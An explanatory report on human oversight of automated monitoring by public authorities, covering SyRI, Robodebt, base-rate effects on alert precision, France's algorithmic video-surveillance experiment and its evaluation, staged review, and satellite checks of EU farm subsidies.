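# Human oversight of automated monitoring in public administration

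## What automated monitoring is and where officials come into it

Automated monitoring in public administration is the use of computer systems to track a population, an area or a flow of records, and to report changes that may call for official action. Welfare agencies use these systems on benefit payments, border services on travel records, farm-subsidy offices on images of fields, and health authorities on disease reports. The systems run continuously or repeatedly, unlike a one-off study of the same data.

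The role of officials in automated monitoring is human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The problem of oversight also arises in systems without artificial intelligence. The EDPS includes systems that follow fixed rules, and a monitoring system might simply compare two lists.

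### Nobody has asked for a decision

Many automated decisions are made in response to an application, such as a claim for housing benefit supported by payslips. The applicant knows a decision is coming, has supplied at least some of the evidence, and will notice if the answer is wrong or doesn't arrive. If the payslips contradict the form, an official can write to the applicant to ask about the discrepancy.

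Automated monitoring takes place without anyone having asked for a decision. It covers everyone in a given register or area, most of whom have done nothing that calls for attention. People may not know the system exists until it leads to an adverse action, meaning a step that harms the person it concerns, such as suspending a payment, imposing a fine or stopping a traveller.

SyRI, a Dutch system, analysed people's records for signs of welfare fraud. These people might well have applied for a benefit, but they had not asked for this analysis. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the participating public bodies first settled on a risk model and sent their records to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names and citizen numbers with codes, combined the files and ran the risk model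 over them. It then restored the identities in the suspicious cases only and passed those cases to the ministry responsible for welfare, which examined them itself. The government's examples of what might count as suspicious included a bank balance that rose sharply within a year and two people who lived together but had reported different addresses.

The result was a "risk notification", which meant, according to the government's explanation of the law, that a person or company was worth investigating. It was not a finding of fraud. The government kept the risk model, the comparison algorithm and the ministry's method secret, so nobody in the files could tell what had drawn attention to them. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and private life, and declared it unlawful. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen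 Borgesius caution that little can be concluded from the judgment about fraud detection systems in general, because the court considered only the circumstances of this one.

Automated monitoring can be used to provide benefits as well as to penalize people. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) refers to the model of a proactive state, which delivers services before citizens request them. Software that finds unclaimed pensions would work much like software that finds overpaid ones. But oversight is more pressing when the software leads to demands for money, because a mistaken demand can do far more harm than a mistaken offer.

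### An invented example: the missing buildings

The following example is invented. A regional tax office charges property tax by floor area and suspects that some owners have built garages and holiday cottages without registering them. Every summer an aircraft photographs the region. Software outlines each roof in the photographs and compares the outlines with the property register.

A signal is a pattern in the data that may point to an event but that no person or system has checked yet. For example, a roof with no matching entry in the register may be an unregistered building. It may also be a greenhouse that the tax rules exempt, a tarpaulin over a boat, or a garage that the owner registered in May but a clerk has not yet entered.

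To avoid investigating tarpaulins, the office sets a threshold. The outline must cover at least 20 square metres and appear in two consecutive summers. A signal that passes the system's threshold and is forwarded for attention is called an alert. The person or business it concerns is called the flagged person, who does not yet know about the alert.

One alert shows what looks like a cottage behind a farmhouse. A caseworker studies the photographs, finds no building permit and opens a case, which is an alert that an authority has taken up for investigation against a person, business or place. Each of these steps is a stage of the monitoring cycle and has its own input, test and output, and a person or machine responsible for it. Software carries out the stages up to and including the alert. Opening the case is the hand-over point, the stage from which nothing further happens unless an official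 decides it. The caseworker may also override the system, which means departing from what it indicates, for example by dismissing a high-confidence alert because the supposed building is a polytunnel.

She writes to the owner at the farmhouse, but he lets it to a tenant, who puts the letter aside. Two months later the office assesses three years of back tax, adds a fine, and deducts both from a refund the owner was expecting. This is the adverse action, and it is how he first learns of the aircraft.

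The owner then shows that the cottage has been on the register since 1987, under the plot next door, which he also owns, and that he has paid tax on it every year. He now needs a remedy, meaning a way to get the wrong action corrected and its effects undone. He must be able to take his objection to an official who has the power to cancel the assessment, and he must get his money back. The office should also correct the register, or next summer's flight will produce the same alert. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers both an accessible way to appeal and a way for affected people's responses to lead to changes in the system.

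The office could have put the hand-over point later, by letting the software send out the assessments itself and having officials look only at objections. The photographs and the threshold would be the same, but the owner would have to do the caseworker's checking, and an owner who did not object would simply pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, came close to this. It matched tax-office data on income with what welfare recipients had reported, and as the EDPS recounts, discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. Robodebt formally had a hand-over point, because staff were responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy.

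Harm can also come before the official's decision. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. A suspect who is released after a human assesses the match has already been arrested. A farmer whose neighbours see an inspector arrive at the gate experiences a milder form of the same harm.

### When the alert is wrong

The cottage produced a false alert, or false positive, which is an alert for an event that did not happen. The opposite error is a miss, or false negative, which is an event that happened but raised no alert, such as a new garage built under trees. False alerts tend to come to light when people object to them. The garage leads to no file or complaint, so the office will learn of it only by searching in some other way.

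Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which here means that they point to buildings really missing from the register. It differs from the share of missing buildings that the system finds. An office could set its threshold so high that nearly every alert was correct, and still miss most of the garages. The base rate is the share of everything monitored in which the event has really occurred, in this case the share of all properties in the region that have an unregistered building. Precision depends on the base rate, so where unregistered buildings are rare, even software that seldom errs can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

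Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alerts, so someone has to decide where to set it. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) describes such a decision in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. Suade Labs, a firm that sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions, generally tuned its model to favour false positives over false negatives, then learned that some users preferred the reverse. It therefore kept a person in charge of tuning the model to suit each user. A tax office cannot do this because it sets one threshold for every owner in the region, even though owners of greenhouses and owners of hidden garages would want different ones.

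### Three positions for the official

Writers on oversight describe the official's position in relation to a loop, the repeating cycle of detection and action. An official in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. An official on the loop watches the system work and can intervene. An official over the loop sets the rules and reviews the totals.

The names vary, which can confuse authorities comparing arrangements. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one supervisory role. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list in-the-loop, on-the-loop and "human-in-command" approaches. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains human-in-command as people determining the system's high-level functioning, which is close to being over the loop.

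A caseworker who signs every tax assessment is in the loop. This position gives the most control over each case and takes the most time, though how much depends on the question. The EDPS observes that an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Similarly, an official can see that there is a roof in seconds, but needs permits, older photographs and perhaps a visit to decide whether the owner owes tax on what lies under it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. For weighty decisions such as withdrawing funds, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review independently,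 which roughly doubles the staff time.

An on-the-loop arrangement might hold each assessment in a queue for ten days and then send it unless an official pulls it out. One official can cover far more files this way, but the control is weaker because it depends on her noticing an unusual file in a long run of ordinary ones. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring.

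An official over the loop reads no individual files. She sets the 20-square-metre threshold and studies a monthly table, so her workload hardly grows with the number of properties. The table can also reveal patterns that no caseworker would see, for instance that half of the cancelled assessments come from one valley full of polytunnels. By then, the growers there have already received their fines. Darapaneni and colleagues note that oversight from this position scales well but that officials notice individual harm late.

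Some automated decisions come too fast for people to approve each one. In a PDPC example, the ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, which no staff could review. Grab also reckoned that a poor allocation usually does little or no harm to life, which matters as much as the speed. The PDPC's framework starts from the probability and severity of harm, and also considers reversibility and practical feasibility. Unlike a trip allocation, a demand for back tax can do real harm and can wait a week for an official to approve it.

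An official's position in the loop does not alone determine how much control she has. Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial monitoring" for setups in which a person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, and distinguish these from setups in which the person's judgement helps determine the result. A caseworker who decides on every assessment with two buttons, "send" and "stop", is in the loop by the usual definition, but she cannot correct the floor area, waive the fine or ask the owner a question. If the assessment is only partly right, she must either issue it unchanged or drop it entirely.

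Authorities can combine the positions, and Darapaneni and colleagues advise doing so according to the stakes. The tax office might let software discard signals below the threshold, require a caseworker to approve every fine, and have the head of section review the totals each month. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which covers behaviour over many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulatory and contractual obligations. The law may narrow the options. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

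### The interests at stake

The public has an interest in finding real events. If some owners hide their garages, the rest pay more or the region has less to spend. The Hague court accepted a similar interest in the SyRI case. It described social security as one of the pillars of Dutch society and thought it sensible for the state to use new technology against fraud, but it objected to what the legislation allowed for that purpose.

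A flagged person has rights to private life, to a fair hearing and to a remedy, but these are hard to use without information. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Philip Alston, as UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, argued that the right to contest a decision is illusory where the existence and workings of an automated system are hidden. The Dutch government replied that fraudsters could use the details of SyRI to escape it. That worry has some basis, since some owners would probably build sheds of 19 square metres if a tax office published its threshold of 20. But the owner of the cottage could have cleared up the mistake in one telephone call if he had known that the office was comparing roofs with plot numbers.

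A third party is anyone other than the flagged person who is affected by the monitoring or by the action that follows. The aircraft photographs every garden in the region, including those of people whose buildings are all in order. The tenant of the farmhouse may have to admit an inspector, and the owner may raise next year's rent to cover the fine. Fair treatment also concerns where the authority looks. If the aircraft flew only over the poorer districts, owners there would face assessments that owners of unregistered pool houses elsewhere escaped. The Hague court connected this to privacy, interpreting the right to private life as including protection against discrimination, stereotyping and stigmatisation in data processing.

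A caseworker can weigh these interests in a single file, but she cannot make up for a system that gets most files wrong. The EDPS says in its checklist that human oversight is no "silver bullet". It considers a system badly designed if people must frequently intervene to prevent harmful outcomes, and advises against deploying it until the risks have been dealt with.

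## Working out what an alert can prove

An official who opens an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct. A supplier's test results are not enough to work this out, because the likelihood also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the monitored cases.

### Rare events and false alerts

In this invented example, a welfare office pays a benefit only to people who live in the country. Its detector compares 1,000,000 payment records with travel data to find recipients who have moved abroad. The base rate is 0.5%, so 5,000 recipients have moved and 995,000 have not. The detector flags 90% of those who have moved and 2% of those who have not.

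This gives 4,500 correct alerts (90% of 5,000) and 19,900 false ones (2% of 995,000). Precision is 4,500 divided by all 24,400 alerts, or 18.4%. More than four in five flagged people still live where they said they did. The system fails to flag the other 500 people who have moved.

An error rate of 2% produces more false alerts than correct ones when it applies to a group 199 times the size of the one the office is looking for. With a base rate of 5%, a much larger share of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

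| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who have moved | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| False alerts | 19,900 | 19,000 |
| Misses | 500 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 18.4% | 70.3% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because the group of people who have not moved is almost as large as before, but the number of correct alerts increases tenfold. An office that relied on a supplier's trial with a 5% base rate would expect seven in ten alerts to be right, but fewer than two in ten would be.

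In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of events that the detector catches and f the share of everything else that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The formula also shows which improvements would raise precision most. If the detector caught every recipient who had moved, precision at the 0.5% base rate would rise only to 20.1%. Halving the wrongly flagged share to 1% would raise it to 31.1%. A second check with the same error rates would leave 4,050 correct and 398 false alerts, a precision of 91%, but only if the two checks made errors independently. If both use the same travel records, a missing return flight will cause the same error in both. A telephone call to the recipient uses a different source.

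Overall accuracy can hide all this. The detector is right about 979,600 of the million records, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

The alerts are still useful. After an alert, the probability that the recipient has moved rises from 0.5% to 18.4%. That is ample reason to look at the file, but stopping the payment on that basis would be very hard to justify.

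### The sign and the legal fact

The calculation so far assumes that the detector measures the event that matters in law, but usually it measures only a sign of that event. People who book trips may cancel them or miss their flights, and those who do leave may not be moving abroad. Some long absences may also be lawful, such as those for medical treatment or study. If half of the 4,500 correct alerts concerned people whose absence the rules allowed, only 2,250 of the 24,400 alerts, or 9.2%, would identify someone who had lost the right to the benefit. The British child benefit checks went wrong because officials treated incomplete travel records as signs that families had left the country.

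Better software can't always show whether a detected event is a crime. A camera may correctly detect a person lying on the pavement, but that person may have fainted, fallen asleep or been knocked down. Only being knocked down suggests a crime, and even then someone has to find out who did it and whether it was deliberate.

In November 2024, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dealt with a similar gap in a ruling on parking charges based on geolocation. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation of a French experiment with video surveillance, includes the ruling in its legal background. When a driver disputes where the car was, the authority must check that the photographs confirm the location in the notice. The recorded position is enough to start a case, but if no time-stamped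 photograph shows the car in its surroundings, the authority must accept any sufficiently argued challenge.

### What French law allowed the cameras to do

The video experiment applied the same distinction on a much larger scale. It started from a shortage of staff, as the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had already bought software to analyse surveillance footage, but its legality was doubtful. In July 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, took the position that only a specific law could authorise such analysis for general policing.

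France enacted such a law on 19 May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. Article 10 allowed software to analyse surveillance images in real time until 31 March 2025. The sole purpose was to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including the transport that served them. A decree listed eight types of event that the software could look for:

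- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- the outbreak of a fire

As the Comité d'évaluation explains, the software could only signal one of these events. It could not by itself be the basis for a decision about an individual or for a prosecution. It had to remain under human control at all times, a rule called the principle of human primacy. The law prohibited facial recognition, other biometric processing and any link to other files of personal data. A prefect, the state's representative in a locality, had to authorise each use, for up to a month at a time. The Constitutional Council accepted these provisions in May 2023, partly because of the human control, but added that a prefect must end an authorisation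 at once when the reasons for it no longer hold.

The national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security services of SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP could all receive alerts, but in practice four bodies took part. SNCF's video operators received alerts on their usual system and could check them against any of 11,000 station cameras. RATP's operators examined each alert in a separate room and passed it to the security control room only if something seemed wrong. The control room then decided whether to send anyone. The Paris police prefecture used trained police video operators at dedicated consoles. During the Cannes film festival, one municipal police officer per shift handled the alerts in a room apart from the main video centre.

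An alert showed the operator which type of event the software had detected and on which camera. The alert did not mark which part of the image had triggered it. RATP would have liked the alert to mark this, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced by the software.

### What the cameras reported

The four bodies used the software at 33 events between April and December 2024, with about 800 cameras in some 70 places. Wintics supplied it to the three Paris users and Videtics to Cannes. The following figures are the users' own counts, as the Comité d'évaluation published them, and precision is calculated from those counts.

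| User and period | Event type | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| RATP, Olympics | Prohibited area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Prohibited area | 893 | 660 | 74% |
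| | Abandoned object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Cannes, film festival | All types | 37,194 | Not given | Not given |

The Paris police produced no statistics for the Olympics themselves, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

The contrast between prohibited areas and abandoned objects fits the base-rate argument, although nobody measured the base rates. Few people have any business on a railway track, so a human shape there is usually the event the software is meant to detect. A station concourse is full of motionless things, and hardly any of them are abandoned bags. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and puddles, reflections and lighting another 35. More seriously, the software sometimes classed people, particularly homeless people, as objects when they were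 sitting or standing still.

Many correct alerts were of no use either. Of SNCF's 102 correct object alerts, 81 concerned cleaning and maintenance equipment, which left 21 that the railway considered relevant. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and found 14 of them operationally relevant, fewer than one in a hundred. This was partly because the stations had unusually large numbers of staff, who could see and deal with problems themselves. But the figures also show that an alert can be correct even when nothing has happened that requires action.

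The committee reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but this figure needs caution. It implies at least 792 correct alerts. Since 102 of these were for objects and five for density, at least 685 would have to be for prohibited areas, more than the 660 counted across all six events. If the Olympics were among those six, the 80% and 660 figures cannot both be right.

Cannes had the worst start. Its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in the 13 days of the festival, about two a minute around the clock. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. The weapons detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed guns that police officers wore close to the body. The city and Videtics then chose better-placed cameras and raised the alert threshold, and results improved at later events. At the Christmas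 market the software detected soldiers' rifles. At the funfair it led officers to a suspected weapon, a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall.

Few alerts led to action on the ground. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, RATP a handful, and SNCF seven, mostly for people in prohibited areas. SNCF's security staff issued one formal report, against a person who had entered a closed tunnel. The report named the video operator who had seen the offence on live images and did not mention the software. Human primacy was meant to work this way, with the operator's own observation supplying the evidence after an alert had directed their attention.

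### Gaps, hidden conditions and drift

The absence of an alert may mean only that the system never received the relevant data. On 30 July 2024 there were crowd difficulties at the Gare de Lyon in Paris. SNCF later checked the cameras it had set up to measure density and found that none had a field of view in which overcrowding could have been visible. Dense crowds hid people from other cameras, and 4G connections sometimes carried too few images per second for the software to work properly. A travel database with no records of land crossings would similarly miss journeys made by land.

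Other conditions are invisible to any sensor. The Comité d'évaluation describes maintenance workers who set off alerts in areas closed to the public, where they look the same on camera whether or not they have permission to be there. A suitcase may appear abandoned while its owner stands just outside the frame. The software also made the opposite error. It could not identify individuals, so a stranger who stopped beside an abandoned bag could pass for its owner. Facial recognition might reduce that error, but the law ruled it out to protect everyone else in the station. The software also could not reliably distinguish people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down, and in Cannes it mistook a kerb for a person on the ground.

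A system that works well at installation can also deteriorate as conditions change, which specialists call drift. Staff calibrated the cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, marking the zones to watch and setting the thresholds. The Games opened in heavy rain, and some cameras had to be taken out of use for a time. At the Gare du Nord, extra furniture and puddles produced false alerts for abandoned objects. A knock or a maintenance visit could shift a camera so that its detection zone no longer covered the right area, causing both false alerts and missed detections until someone recalibrated the camera.

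The state had decided against software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses. This kept the system's behaviour stable, but people had to notice each change and adjust the settings. The Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement during the experiment to better calibration and more practised staff, both of which a fully automated version would have lacked.

### Why errors were hard to count

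To find events that the software missed, someone has to watch the footage it analysed. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for such checks on a sample of footage, but only some users carried them out, and only occasionally. SNCF searched its incident records for events that the software should have caught and found none. This is weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because the records would not include incidents that nobody noticed.

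The Paris police carried out no such checks unprompted. At Vaires-sur-Marne, where cameras watched a closed riverbank near the rowing events, the software detected two police patrols. Committee members asked whether it had missed any others. Nobody knew until the police checked at the committee's request and found that there had been only two. The committee would also have liked staff to stage intrusions and leave bags unattended, so that everyone knew in advance what the software should detect.

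Threshold settings made the problem worse. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. Cannes had no density alerts during its whole festival, which the committee attributes to the high threshold. A lack of alerts alone doesn't show whether there was nothing to detect or the system missed everything. All five of SNCF's density alerts at the Olympics were correct, but this 100% precision doesn't measure how many crowds the system missed. For the same reason, the table above cannot show the share of events detected, which was 90% in the welfare example.

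Even the line between correct and false alerts was uncertain. The committee separates technical false positives, where the software misreads the image, from operational ones, where it detects what it should but the result is of no interest. An alert for a maintenance worker on the tracks is therefore technically correct but an operational false positive. Each user decided for itself what was relevant. SNCF dismissed a bucket or a broom because anyone could see what it was or what it contained, but treated an opaque rubbish bag as potentially relevant because its contents were hidden. One worker who stayed in a prohibited area could also set off a series of alerts, so totals depended on the minimum interval between them, which RATP set at 30 seconds. Comparisons between users are therefore rough. An authority that buys a system because of its published precision should first ask what the supplier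 counted as correct.

### The argument over continuing

People who had read the same figures disagreed about the evidence. In their *Rapport d'information* (February 2025) for the Senate's law committee, the senators Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They proposed extending the experiment with changes, including better training, clearer information for the public and a stronger evaluation. All four users wanted to continue. The senators also argued that interventions were an incomplete measure of value, because an alert can help an operator who looks at the screen and rightly decides to do nothing.

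The two senators cited the evaluation committee's conclusion that neither the design nor the operation of the experiment infringed public freedoms. CNIL carried out nine inspections during and after the Games and told the senators that the uses it had seen were generally those the law allowed. The only procedural breach they mentioned was that a Paris police order appeared five days after the cameras began operating.

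The government has gone further than the senators. When the Senate debated a longer extension in May 2026, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. He presented it as merely helping operators who face many screens and need to know when something abnormal happens. De La Gontrie, who had co-written the case for prolonging the experiment, accused the government of making it permanent by stealth and reminded Nuñez that the software had done badly with crowd movements and weapons.

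Rights bodies have objections that would apply even if the system performed well. In its opinion on the 2023 bill, CNIL warned that even an experimental deployment was a turning point, because it could bring mass collection of personal data and automated surveillance in real time. In June 2024 the national human rights commission, CNCDH, doubted that human control would be real. It cited automation bias and expected officers to end up carrying out the machine's suggestions instead of checking them. The experiment provides some evidence against this, since RATP's operators passed on only a tiny share of alerts. But they worked in well-staffed stations with a system on trial, and a tired officer in an ordinary week might behave differently.

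The campaign group La Quadrature du Net, in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), opposes the technology altogether. It describes a strategy of small steps, in which each extension appears modest and the public never has a real debate about them as a whole. It notes that the authorities had found the required risk of terrorism or serious harm at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

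A longer experiment could answer some of the open questions, but only if the users count what the software misses. Otherwise it will produce more alerts of the same uncertain value. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net could not say whether the evaluation committee would continue its work.

### The law in late 2026

The experiment first expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council rejected the amendment on procedural grounds in April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Parliament later revived the experiment until 31 December 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps.

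The RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 extends it again, to the end of 2030, and allows the software to be used to protect more sites. These are buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. An authorisation for these sites can last three months and be renewed while the threat persists, which La Quadrature du Net fears will make the surveillance almost permanent. Accounts differ on where the cameras may operate. Public Sénat reported in May that the bill would allow them inside the buildings, but La Quadrature du Net describes the adopted law as covering the surroundings.

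The interior minister still has to name the places in an order. Lawyers were waiting for it in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The article also confirms that the ban on biometric data and facial recognition remains, and that a human operator still decides what follows an alert. The permitted uses exclude political demonstrations and routine analysis by a city on its own initiative. On 30 January 2026, the Conseil d'État sided with CNIL against Nice and held that no law authorises the systematic algorithmic analysis of surveillance images.

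A separate bill could change that. The *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) aims, according to its title, to bring algorithmic video surveillance into general use. It reached the Senate on 12 May 2026 and went to the law committee, the last step recorded in the Assemblée nationale's file.

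## Dividing the monitoring cycle into stages

The first run of the welfare office's detector produced 4,500 correct alerts and 19,900 false ones. If the office investigated all 24,400 people, it would spend most of its time on people who had never moved. Authorities that monitor large numbers of cases usually divide the work into stages instead. They run a quick test on every case, and each later test takes more work but is run only on the cases that remain.

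Suppose a full investigation takes two hours, and a clerk needs five minutes to compare an alert with a second set of records. Investigating all one million recipients would take two million hours, and investigating only the alerts would take 48,800 hours. If clerks compare the alerts first and 8,255 remain, as in the calculation below, the comparisons and remaining investigations would take about 18,500 hours in total.

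Dividing the cycle into stages also reduces the burden on recipients. A recipient need not do anything while a clerk compares records, but a letter asking her to prove where she lives takes up her time and worries her. The office should therefore finish the tests that need no contact before it writes to anyone. But it should not keep checking for months without telling her, because she may be able to settle the matter at once, as the owner of the cottage could have done, and each further check adds more of her data to the file. The office should contact her when the available records can't answer the question, and before it takes any adverse action.

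### What to settle for each stage

Before a stage begins, an authority has to specify the input, the test, the possible outputs, the time limit, the responsible person and the record. The welfare office might specify them as follows for the clerk's comparison.

| Item | The clerk's comparison |
|---|---|
| Input | The alert, the travel record behind it, and the recipient's employment and tenancy records |
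| Test | Do wages from a local employer or a current tenancy suggest that the recipient still lives in the country? |
| Possible outputs | Close the alert, pass it to a caseworker, or mark it "cannot tell" |
| Time limit | Ten working days, after which the head of the records team must decide what to do with it |
| Responsible person | The head of the records team |
| Record | The sources consulted, their dates, the result and the clerk's reason |

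The "cannot tell" output matters because some people appear in few records. A pensioner who lives with her daughter has no wages or tenancy, and a clerk with only two choices would have to treat the lack of records as either innocent or suspicious.

A time limit needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. In a backlog, moving overdue alerts forward automatically means people are investigated before anyone has checked their alerts, while closing them automatically means cases that need investigation are missed. Our invented office sends overdue alerts to a named person, which works only while there are few of them.

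The record should cover closed alerts as well as those that go forward. Otherwise, nobody can later sample the closed alerts to estimate how many the clerk closed wrongly.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the clerk's comparison keeps 95% of the correct alerts and clears 80% of the false ones.

| | After the detector | After the clerk's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 4,275 |
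| False alerts | 19,900 | 3,980 |
| Misses | 500 | 725 |
| Precision | 18.4% | 51.8% |

Just over half the remaining alerts are now correct, at the price of 225 more misses.

The effect is easier to work out with odds, meaning the number of correct alerts for each false one:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of correct alerts kept ÷ share of false alerts kept)

The detector's odds of a correct alert to a false one are 4,500 to 19,900, or 0.226. The clerk's review multiplies these odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, giving 1.07 correct alerts for each false one. A clerk who forwarded every alert would add expense without changing the odds. Closing half the alerts at random would also leave the odds unchanged, and would lose half the correct alerts.

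A third check with the same rates would raise precision to 83.6%, but it would also bring the total number of misses to 939. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action that follows. A precision of 51.8% may be high enough for a polite telephone call, but it is far too low for stopping a payment.

The gain is smaller if both checks use the same source. Suppose missing return journeys caused 15,000 of the false alerts, and the clerk consults the same travel records, so she can't clear any of them. If she clears 80% of the other 4,900, then 15,980 false alerts remain and precision is only 21.1%. The office still has to make 24,400 comparisons and loses 225 correct alerts.

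A different source, such as the employment records that officials stopped consulting in the British child benefit checks, could correct the error. But databases with different names may share a source. If the address register takes its records of departures from the travel database, their agreement proves very little. The office should also measure the clerk's rates on alerts that the detector has already produced, because a trial on ordinary records would contain many easy cases that never reach her.

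### Farm subsidies: from a sample to every field

The European Union's farm subsidies go through a staged cycle every year. National paying agencies pay farmers by area, on conditions that vary between schemes. EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), a set of slides on the common agricultural policy (CAP), reports that before 2023 agencies checked the farming activities of a 5% sample of farmers, using one or two satellite images or a visit. Farmers often thought these checks unfair, complaining of exaggerated penalties and of inspectors who pursued the last square metre.

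In 2018 the EU began to allow an alternative that covered every applicant. *DIAS for CAP Checks by Monitoring*, by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes it as a largely automated comparison of applications with satellite evidence. Its successor is the area monitoring system. According to the European Commission's *The operation of the new delivery model by the Member States* (2026), member states must now use satellite images wherever technically possible to monitor whether farmers meet the conditions for payment.

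Agencies can send inspectors to a small sample of farms but not to every field in the country, so full coverage depends on software reaching a decision on most parcels without human help.

The cycle starts when the farmer declares the boundaries and use of each parcel in an online application, usually in May. The agency fills in what it already knows, and the program warns the farmer about apparent mistakes before submission. In *JRC CbM and SEN4CAP*, the Joint Research Centre treats these declarations as the best crop map available, so the software looks for evidence that confirms them and doesn't need to draw its own map. Officials are then free to work on the declarations that remain unconfirmed.

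The evidence comes from the EU's Sentinel satellites. Sentinel-2 photographs the same land about every five days, at a resolution of 10 metres. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works at night and through cloud but is harder to interpret. For each parcel, the software turns the images into a series of measurements over the season. A common one is the vegetation index NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

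The two terms are the amounts of light the land reflects in each band. Healthy leaves reflect much of the near-infrared light and absorb much of the red, so a growing crop has a high value and bare soil a low one.

A marker is a pattern in these measurements that indicates a particular farming activity. Mowing typically appears as a sudden drop in the index followed by regrowth, and ploughing as a period of bare soil. A sequence of markers can also show whether events happened in the expected order.

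### Green, yellow and red in Slovenia

The markers feed into a decision that agencies describe as a traffic light. Green means that the evidence confirms the parcel meets the condition, yellow that it is inconclusive, and red that the parcel appears to break the condition. Sinergise's *Traffic Light System Examples* sets out how this worked in Slovenia in 2021 for the basic payment, which required only that somebody farmed the land. For fields with annual crops, the software asked these questions in order:

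1. Are there enough usable satellite observations? If not, the parcel is yellow.
2. Was there enough vegetation between 1 May and 15 October? One supposed maize field was bare for nearly the whole season.
3. Does the parcel have a single use? The software tested this only on parcels of at least nine image pixels, about 900 square metres.
4. Do the measurements fit the declared group of crops? If so, the parcel is green.
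5. If they fit another use, is there evidence of farming? A field that looks like grassland is green if the software detects mowing, and one that clearly carries another crop is also green.
6. If the crop remains uncertain, did bare soil appear? This suggests ploughing, so the parcel is green. Parcels with no sign of farming are yellow.

A farmer could therefore declare winter barley, grow maize and still get a green light. The declaration was wrong, but the land was farmed, as the law required for this payment. Software that flagged every mismatch between declaration and image would have sent officials thousands of errors that did not affect the payment.

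Slovenia monitored 171,365 parcels with annual crops, and 155,856 of them, or 91%, turned green at the fourth question. Of 394,739 grassland parcels, more than 360,000 matched the declared group and showed at least one mowing. At most about 50,000 of these 566,000 parcels, or 9%, could have ended up yellow, and later questions cleared some of those. These figures come from the system's builder and measure how much work the software removed, not what share of green parcels met the condition.

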